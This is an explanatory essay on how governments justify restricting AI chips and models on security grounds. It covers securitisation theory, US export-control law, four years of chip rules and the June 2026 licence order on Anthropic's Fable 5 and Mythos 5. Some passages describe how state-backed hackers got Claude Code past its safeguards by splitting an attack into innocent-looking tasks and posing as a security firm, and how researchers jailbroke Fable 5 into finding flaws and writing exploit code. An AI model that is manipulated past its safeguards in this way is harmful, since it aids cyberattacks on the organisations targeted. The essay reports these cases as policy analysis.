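# National security justifications for restricting AI and computing power: secrecy, scientific exchange and safeguards

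## What does a security justification allow a government to do?

Governments have long restricted trade in weapons and in goods that help to make them. In recent years, several have extended the practice to artificial intelligence (AI). They limit sales of the specialised chips that supply computing power (compute), and some also limit access to AI models, data and research contacts. They usually justify these limits on national security grounds, arguing that a rival state could use the technology to build weapons or break into computer networks. In law, this justification often lets officials act faster and explain less than they could in ordinary economic policy. Critics fear that such powers lead to surveillance, central control and secrecy, and that they harm science.

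### Two tariffs on chips

Two American duties on imported semiconductors, announced about three weeks apart, show what the justification changes.

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) justified a new duty on Chinese chips as trade policy, under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, a provision against unfair foreign practices. USTR opened an investigation of China's chip industry in December 2024, received 26 written comments, held a public hearing and put the comments and a transcript online. Its *Notice of Action* (2025) explains why USTR considered China's conduct unreasonable and how that conduct burdened American commerce. USTR set the new duty at 0% for 18 months, on top of an existing 50% tariff. The duty will rise in June 2027 to a rate that USTR must announce at least 30 days ahead.

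President Trump imposed the other duty on national security grounds, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. The public could comment here too, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department office that also runs export controls, invited written comments at the start of its investigation. The Commerce Secretary then sent Trump a report. On 14 January 2026 Trump signed Proclamation 11002, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), which put a 25% duty with no end date on certain advanced computing chips from the next day. The proclamation summarizes the secretary's findings, including that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. But the government had not released the report when it announced the duty, according to Mondaq's *Initial Section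 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*, although the statute eventually requires a public version.

The comparison is not exact, because USTR's duty covers a broad range of Chinese semiconductors while the proclamation covers a narrow class of advanced ones from any country. The economic and security justifications also overlap. USTR listed "economic security risks" among its reasons, and Section 232 allows officials to count economic welfare as part of national security. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research and start-ups, so whether a chip counts as a threat may depend on where its buyer installs it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Trump had announced a month earlier that Nvidia and AMD could sell two advanced chips to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. The proclamation's duty is also 25%, which suggests that revenue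 played some part, though its stated basis is domestic supply.

Court scrutiny also differs, because the trade route made officials answer objections on a public record. In *HMTX Industries LLC v. US* (2025), importers challenged earlier Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods. The trial court had ordered USTR to explain how it considered significant public comments, according to Fed Circuit Blog (2025). USTR invoked the "foreign affairs exception", which frees some diplomatic decisions from ordinary rule-making procedure, but the trial court and the Federal Circuit both rejected that argument, according to *Federal Circuit Affirms Lawfulness of Section 301 Lists 3 and 4A Tariffs* (2025). The judges upheld the tariffs after USTR gave fuller reasons.

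A presidential decision under Section 232 gives a court much less to examine, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute behind the HMTX ruling, binds agencies and not the president. Judges have generally asked whether a president stayed within Section 232, without reweighing the finding of a threat. They are far more willing to rule on what a law permits than to second-guess a president about whether a danger exists. In 2025, for example, the Federal Circuit held that Trump's tariffs under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, exceeded the authority in that Act, as Clark Hill's *Federal Circuit upholds Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese imports* (2025) reported.

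### Securitisation

Scholars of international relations use the term securitisation for moving an issue out of normal politics by treating it as a matter of security. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard version of the idea in their 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In their scheme, governments ignore some issues, handle others through public debate and settled procedures, and exempt securitised issues from those procedures.

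Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises how a security justification works. Someone in authority, such as a minister or a president, declares an existential threat to a "referent object", meaning something with an accepted claim to survive. This is often the state, but it may be an economy or a nation's identity. An audience, which may be the public or a much smaller circle of political and military elites, then has to accept the claim. If it does, the government can justify emergency measures that break the usual rules. Without that acceptance, the declaration is only a "securitising move".

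The chip duty fits the scheme only partly. The Commerce Secretary and the president declared a threat to American industrial and military strength. But Congress had agreed to the exceptional power in 1962, when it wrote Section 232, and nobody had to claim that the country's survival was at stake. Export controls work similarly. Officials activate a standing power by making a security finding, without a dramatic emergency.

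In his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver treated saying "security" as an act, comparable to making a promise. He argued that a state claims a special right when it names a development a security problem, and that the state and its elites decide how far that right goes. In his words, "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". One of his cases was Cold War Europe, where communist governments regarded almost all social contact with the West as potentially dangerous. Western supporters of détente tried to persuade them to treat more of it as ordinary politics. Wæver called this desecuritisation, and he generally preferred it to treating issues as security problems.

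AI lends itself to a securitising move because the audience has little to check the claim against. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work), predicts that abstract threats meet little resistance when nobody has direct experience to the contrary. This prediction rests on theory rather than measurement, but it is plausible for systems that few people outside the leading companies have tested. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that security language turns choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. Its main complaint, however, is that such language helps companies resist regulation, so security arguments can be used to remove restrictions as well as to justify them. Amazon, for instance, told the US government in 2025 that open markets best served national security.

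Governments mean different things by "safety". *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps which terms occur near one another in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" had its strongest link with health in the European Union's texts, and with robustness and reliability in the American ones. The Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, had its strongest link with stability. Word patterns are better evidence of what officials associate with safety than of what they do. The American sample is also dated, because it includes President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

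### What if the threat is real?

Many people's first reaction to securitisation theory is that some threats are real, and that it is unfair to treat warnings about them as political manoeuvres. A minister who warns of an approaching army is describing a real danger, and an official who warns that an AI model can find software flaws faster than anyone can repair them may be doing the same.

Taureck (2006), in *Securitization theory and securitization studies*, replied that critics mistake the purpose of the theory. It is a tool for tracing what happens when someone invokes security. Whether the danger exists and whether the response is right are separate questions. A warning, true or false, can move a decision to a smaller group and loosen the rules around it. This defence is sound, but a theory that cannot be used to distinguish a justified emergency from a pretext is of limited use to a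 legislature deciding whether to grant the powers a government seeks.

In *Symposium introduction*, Rita Floyd adapts conditions from the ethics of war to judge when a security threat justifies breaking the rules. She accepts that people can study how threats are constructed without denying that real ones exist, and holds that only a real threat can provide this justification. There must be an objective existential threat to something that deserves protection, and the actor must sincerely intend to protect it. The expected good must exceed the expected harm, and exceptional measures must have better prospects than less harmful alternatives. The measures should address only that threat, and they must end once officials have neutralised it.

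Ian Loader, a criminologist responding to Floyd, observed that officials often deny they are securitising anything, so they may dispute that the conditions apply to them. The conditions are also difficult to apply to AI restrictions because most conditions require facts about the threat and the measure's likely effect, and the government that wants the restriction often holds those facts.

### The legal tools

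Export controls forbid sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government licence. The main American rules for civilian technology with military uses are the Export Administration Regulations. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the customer and the intended use. The rules can also cover a chip made abroad if its maker used certain American software or equipment.

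Some controls apply to particular customers. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and people to whom nobody may supply specified items without a licence. The Commerce Department publishes the list, so sellers and targets can see who is on it. The department can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that a licence requirement applies to it immediately, without public rulemaking. Competitors and researchers may learn of the letter only if the company or the department discloses it.

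Exports can also happen without anything leaving the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip-making technology to a Chinese colleague in the same laboratory, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. This rule would be very difficult for universities if it covered all their work, but the regulations largely exempt fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share.

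Other tools restrict information directly. Classification limits a document or fact to people with official clearance. It mostly applies to the government's own information. One exception is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. A secrecy order bars an inventor from disclosing an invention described in a patent application. In prepublication review, researchers submit a paper to an official body, which can ask them to change or withhold it.

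Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *AI Policy Levers*, surveyed ten such tools and estimated how likely the US government was, given the politics at the time, to use each on AI for security purposes. They found export controls and limits on foreign investment already in use and expected more of both. They thought wide use of secrecy orders was highly unlikely outside a crisis, partly because AI researchers post their results online almost immediately. They also thought a "born secret" rule for AI was very unlikely unless security concerns rose substantially.

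### Chips, models, data and people

The tools differ because they control different kinds of things. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them, stop them at a port and demand records of who bought them. But a foreign customer can rent computing power from a data centre abroad without importing any chips.

A government can order a developer that sells access to an AI model over the internet to cut customers off. The US Commerce Department did this in June 2026, when it told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. With an open-weight model, the developer has published the weights, which are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Anyone with enough compute can then run a copy, and no later order can recall every copy.

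Data is as easy to copy as a model, but it often raises a different concern, because medical or location records can expose the people they describe even if no one trains an AI system on them. People also carry knowledge that customs officers cannot inspect. Governments control the movement of that knowledge through visas and the deemed-export rule, and they lose talent as a result. Fischer and colleagues judged that stricter visa vetting might prevent some espionage while making American companies and universities less competitive.

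Controls on chips, students and data each need their own security case. Evidence that a rival's military needs advanced chips may support a chip control, but it does not show that a university should turn away a doctoral student or that a hospital should stop sharing records with a foreign laboratory.

### Secrecy about research and secrecy about reasons

A government can use security to justify withholding research, such as a finding, a method or a model's weights, from people who might misuse it. It can also withhold the evidence or the standard behind a restriction. It can do either without the other. For example, it could ask a laboratory to hold back a technique for attacking software and still publish the test it applied. In the case of the chip tariff, the government kept only its reasons secret. The chips were ordinary commercial products, but the report that found them a threat was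 not published.

Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) designates a system as a "covered frontier model" when its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The order provides for the government to see such models before any other outside organisation, on a nominally voluntary basis. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, a published law that allows the EU's AI Office to demand access to general-purpose models in order to evaluate them. RUSI accepts that such access is neither new nor necessarily illegitimate, but objects to criteria that outsiders cannot see.

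Secrecy about research holds back scientists who could have built on the work. Outsiders can still argue that a restriction is too broad or no longer serves its purpose, but only if the government's reasons are public. An engineer who knows that a restricted item is freely on sale in another country cannot show that the control is pointless without knowing what it is meant to prevent. A judge cannot ask whether officials considered an objection if the objectors never saw the government's case. Security agencies decide what to classify, so the people who claim there is a threat also choose who can check that claim.

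The two kinds of secrecy sometimes overlap, because a full account of why a model is dangerous might include the flaw an attacker needs. This overlap justifies withholding only the flaw. The government can still name the type of harm, the legal standard and the people it consulted, and show the technical details to reviewers with clearance.

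## How strong is the security case for restricting AI chips?

Restricting chips makes a country safer only if advanced AI gives a rival something dangerous, the rival needs a lot of chips to get it, and the restriction keeps those chips away long enough to matter. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, so there are four years of results to examine.

### Why chips suit regulators

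Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and compute, and only compute comes from physical goods. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) used that difference to make the first full argument for controlling compute. Tim Hwang had already pointed to the importance of computing hardware in 2018.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence", a paper by 19 researchers from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, gives four reasons why computing power is practical to regulate. It is detectable, because a leading model usually needs thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because governments can keep chips from particular buyers. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and calculate how many operations they perform. The fourth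 reason is that a few companies dominate key stages of production. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States therefore needs help from only a few companies and governments to restrict supply worldwide.

Chips also matter after training, because every running copy of a model needs them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a country's power may come to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They compare AI chips to the uranium that governments guard to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They want states to track high-end chips by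 monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and building location features into the hardware.

Only part of this argument applies to American policy towards China. Hendrycks and his co-authors want chip controls mainly to stop "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They would restrain a great power through deterrence, with each side able to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects. Unlike a terrorist group, China can respond to a chip embargo by building its own chip industry.

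Sastry and colleagues also list weaknesses in their own proposal. Some narrow AI systems, including specialised military ones, could be dangerous with very little compute. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Restrictions also give buyers a reason to smuggle chips, look for loopholes or set up a separate supply chain.

### The evidence of a threat

The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the official reasons in its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026). The bureau warns that advanced models could help foreign militaries and intelligence services develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, spy on and disrupt computer networks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. The obvious example of AI already being used in such a way is an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude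 models, disclosed in November 2025.

Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and telling Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm. Claude then looked for weaknesses in the targets' networks, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people making a few key decisions. The group succeeded against a small number of targets. Claude made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work.

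The case is good evidence that a state's hackers will use capable AI when they can get it. It is weaker evidence for chip controls, because the attackers used an American model over the internet and needed no advanced chips of their own. Anthropic stopped them by closing their accounts. Chip controls would matter at the next step, when a group that has lost its access wants to run many copies of a model on its own hardware. Most of the details also come only from Anthropic, which has publicly supported chip controls.

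### Four years of changing rules

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China. The rule covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, because developers train large models on thousands of linked chips. It cut off sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with slower connections that kept them just outside the rule. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

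The Bureau of Industry and Security's revised rule of October 2023, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, brought those chips under control. The bureau stopped testing connection speed and relied on processing power, including processing power per unit of chip area. Exporters also had to notify the government about some chips just below the limit, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, and they needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's offices anywhere in the world. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

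In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended licensing requirements to most of the world. It sorted countries into tiers and covered the weights of some advanced models. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to places that accepted safety and security conditions. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

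They never had to, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The announcement stated only an intent to rescind the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, and the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Some accounts nevertheless treat the rule as rescinded from May 2025.

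The diffusion rule had moved the 2023 requirement on Chinese companies' foreign offices to another part of the regulations, so exporters could reasonably wonder whether that requirement had lapsed too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said it had not in guidance of 31 May 2026. The bureau formally rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026 and stated that it had never enforced it, but it kept a few provisions, including the worldwide reach of its controls on chips made abroad with American technology.

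Policy on direct sales to China changed direction several times over the same period. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. After a summit with President Xi Jinping that October, Trump announced in December that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200. In January 2026 the government began to consider H200 licences case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). These reviews may have been hurried. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the official overseeing the bureau had pressed staff to speed up approvals, citing three people with knowledge of the matter.

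Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's chip family in the three months to 25 October 2026. By then Beijing had become the main obstacle. It withheld approval for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s piled up in Hong Kong. In November Nvidia told investors it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

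The November 2026 rule covers a different route, in which a Chinese company rents chips located in another country. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reported that the rule followed a scandal at Nvidia that had heightened concern about Chinese companies renting its chips in Southeast Asia. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees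 a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient belongs to an American company.

The bureau exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. This narrows the rule, but a company can use the same chips to recommend videos one month and train a general-purpose model the next. The control covers such a change of use, though enforcement depends on someone noticing it.

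Congress may soon tighten the rules again. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), one would impose a ban of at least 18 months on sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. For now, American companies can still sell H200s to China with a licence.

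### Have the controls worked?

If the aim was to stop China from getting advanced American chips, the controls have had gaps throughout. Chinese companies bought versions that Nvidia designed to fit the rules, and they rented chips abroad. Others obtained chips illegally. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with its chips into China. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), adds that no company could stop smuggling alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors would respond with chip tracking, which raises its own questions about surveillance.

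Chip controls can still have some effect when smugglers get around them. Smugglers charge more than ordinary sellers and cannot easily offer repairs, and a developer that depends on them cannot plan a data centre years ahead. The question is how much these obstacles have slowed Chinese AI.

One rough measure of the case's strength is how far Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed models, which are American. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the leading Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American open-weight model about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

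That is a small lead after four years of controls, but it could still be useful. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, a delay of several months gives companies time to repair some of them before anyone can download an equivalent model. But a delay falls far short of denying China a capability. At the December hearing, Scott said the "door must be slammed shut" on chips going to China.

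These estimates also leave a lot out. They compare models that people outside the developer can use, and developers in either country may have better ones they have not released. Chinese developers can narrow the gap without more chips by training their models on the answers of American ones (distillation). Comparing the best models also reveals little about how many copies each country can run, which a chip shortage might affect most. China's military is even harder to assess, because public benchmarks do not measure its systems or show how much compute it has.

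### Slowing China or pushing it to build its own chips

Critics argue that the controls have helped China's chipmakers. A Chinese AI company that cannot buy from Nvidia must buy from a domestic supplier such as Huawei, which gains revenue and learns from its customers' complaints. Programmers then write software for Huawei's chips, which makes other customers more willing to buy them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that America does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He has a commercial interest in this view, but it could still be correct. If Chinese chips become good enough, American controls will achieve little, a problem that export lawyers call foreign availability.

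Beijing's response to the H200 gives the critics some support. Beijing restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed more compute. But Washington was willing to sell at the time. If Beijing turns away American chips when it can have them, relaxing the controls may not keep China dependent on American suppliers either. China's push for self-sufficiency also began before the controls, though they may have made it more urgent. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 industrial plan a year later.

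Supporters reply that the gap between Chinese and American models would have been even smaller without the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave them some evidence in a 2024 interview when he said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. DeepSeek's success with H800s is consistent with both views. It trained a strong model on weakened chips, perhaps partly because scarcity forced its engineers to be efficient, but with more and better chips it could have run more experiments and served more users.

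The size of the gap cannot settle this, since both sides can explain a gap of three months. If the controls restrict supply, an H200 should cost noticeably more in China than elsewhere, and the difference should shrink as Chinese chips improve. To test whether the controls sped up China's chip industry, researchers could compare its growth since 2022 with its earlier trend, and with the growth of Chinese industries that had similar state support but faced no foreign embargo.

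The policy reversals also serve as rough experiments. Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the months before November 2026. If their models now improve faster than those of comparable companies that got none, a lack of chips was probably holding them back. The comparison would be imperfect because the companies that obtained chips were among the largest and might have improved faster anyway. Records of postponed training runs would be better evidence, but developers rarely publish them.

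The controls may well have slowed China's AI models and still leave the country with a stronger chip industry. If so, the strength of the security case depends heavily on timing. A short delay now is valuable to someone who expects AI to bring a decisive military advantage within a few years, even if China makes excellent chips in the 2030s. Someone who expects a long competition will worry more about losing the Chinese market and the influence that came with it.

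### Why a fixed compute threshold wears out

Many compute rules rely on a numerical threshold. The diffusion rule, for example, would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Such a threshold is easy to check, but as algorithms improve, the same number of operations can train a more capable model.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Suppose a regulator decides that a model trained with 10^26 operations is dangerous and sets the limit there. At that rate, a developer could reach the same capability with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and about 2.8 × 10^24 after two.

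The number of chips falls at the same rate. An H200 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers often use for training. Running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, it would complete about 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

| Years after the limit is set | Operations needed for the same capability | H200s needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | about 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | about 5,400 |
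| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 900 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | about 150 |

At the start, the developer needs one of the world's largest data centres, which would be difficult to hide, but three years later it needs only a few rows of equipment. The pace of progress is uncertain, but slower progress would only delay the problem. If efficiency only tripled each year, the requirement would still fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years.

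Uranium differs from computing power because physics largely determines how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, and engineers cannot cut that amount to a sixth every year. A regulator who wants to keep a particular AI capability from a rival has to keep lowering the limit on computing power, which extends the rule to smaller companies, universities and ordinary data centres. If the limit stays fixed, the capability that justified the rule soon requires less computing power than the limit. A fixed limit still covers the largest new models, so it may suit a government that only wants to monitor the most advanced models.

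Sastry and his co-authors recommend that governments exempt small-scale computing from their controls and review those controls periodically. If algorithms keep improving at this speed, these recommendations will conflict, because each revision will lower the limit further into small-scale computing.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips has the same weakness. It applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Each of the Chinese internet companies that obtained 10,000 H200s has about thirteen times that amount. At a sixfold annual gain, the bureau would have to cut the limit to about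 333,000 units by November 2028 to hold back the same capability, which is equivalent to about 21 H200s, or three standard servers.

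## How were export controls applied to two AI models in June 2026?

Export controls on chips do not restrict access to a model offered over the internet, because customers can use it without receiving any hardware. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to control that access directly by ordering Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person use two new models. It withdrew the order 18 days later. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) described this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

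### From release to withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to a model called Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing programme. It kept the model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). On 9 June Anthropic released two successors built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners, to use in defending computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards.

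Those safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that could help a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. Someone who gets past the classifiers may therefore have unlocked only a harmless task that was blocked as a precaution, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past the model's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, that led Fable 5 to identify several weaknesses in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness.

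The government learned of Amazon's findings, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to obtain a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Under the deemed-export rule, this included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, except permanent residents. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

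Although the letter did not forbid Americans from using the models, Anthropic shut both down for everyone within hours because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

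| Dates (2026) | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, as Anthropic restored their access |
| From 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with other partners still waiting |

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though it had fewer safeguards, probably because officials could vet its short list of known users one by one, while anyone could open an account and use Fable 5.

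### The legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export-control expert told Reuters the department had never used this power before.

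The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. It allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both provisions existed before anyone offered a model like Fable 5, and the department stretched them in three ways.

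First, the letter treated an AI model as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item. A blueprint for a missile part is an easy example. The letter did not identify the item for which Fable 5 supplied the necessary information. The diffusion rule had covered model weights, which Rozenshtein considers the best fit for export law. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on them alone would have affected only the company's foreign employees.

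The government could argue that some of a model's answers, such as detailed help with an attack on a computer network, are technology. Rozenshtein thinks this reading is arguable. It would support a control on those answers, but Lutnick's letter also stopped a foreign customer from using Fable 5 to translate a contract.

Second, the department treated remote use as an export. The bureau had said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting foreign customers use software on a remote server is not an export, provided the company does not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Companies built their businesses on that advice, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website in late June. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give the department power over remote use, which suggests that many in Congress read the existing law the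 same way.

Third, officials used a rule about military intelligence users in named countries to restrict the models worldwide, requiring a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that worry to justify such a broad requirement.

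The best defence of such a broad ban is that one limited to the named countries might have changed very little. A hostile user can disguise their location or work through someone in a friendly country, and Chinese state hackers had already used Claude in 2025 even though Anthropic blocks access from China. Rozenshtein points out, however, that a blanket ban is a precaution, and that the department could justify it only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. The two sides disagreed about whether they were.

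### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks gave the fullest public account of the government's side in a post on X the day after the order. He had been the White House's lead adviser on AI and now co-chaired a presidential council on science and technology. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) quotes the post, which Sacks presented as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the barrier between Fable 5 and the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government then acted "reluctantly". Sacks argued that a bypass could not be called minor if it let people operate a cyberweapon.

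Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had exposed a few minor weaknesses that were already known. It argued that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard, applied to every company, would stop nearly all releases of advanced models.

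By 30 June Anthropic had also reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. It said every model it tested, even its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the code that demonstrated the exploit. If this is right, it is a clear case of foreign availability, because a Chinese agency could have done the same work with a Chinese model.

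Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but it named the models, and others could repeat the tests. More than a hundred security specialists took a similar view in an open letter, describing models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the department's own researchers considered even the old safeguards strong, it is harder to see why the department thought an immediate worldwide ban was necessary.

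The government's position is stronger if it was concerned about what a later bypass might unlock. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Some of those abilities were not freely available elsewhere. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American government assessment, published in July, of Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model. The testers used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. With their safeguards switched off, the best closed models gained the ability to run any code in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. The safeguards on the best American models were therefore blocking access to a valuable ability, though no published evidence shows that Amazon's method came close to unlocking it.

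Semafor reported, citing one unnamed source, that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned this in their conversations about the jailbreak. This suspicion would help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, when the jailbreak concerned Fable 5.

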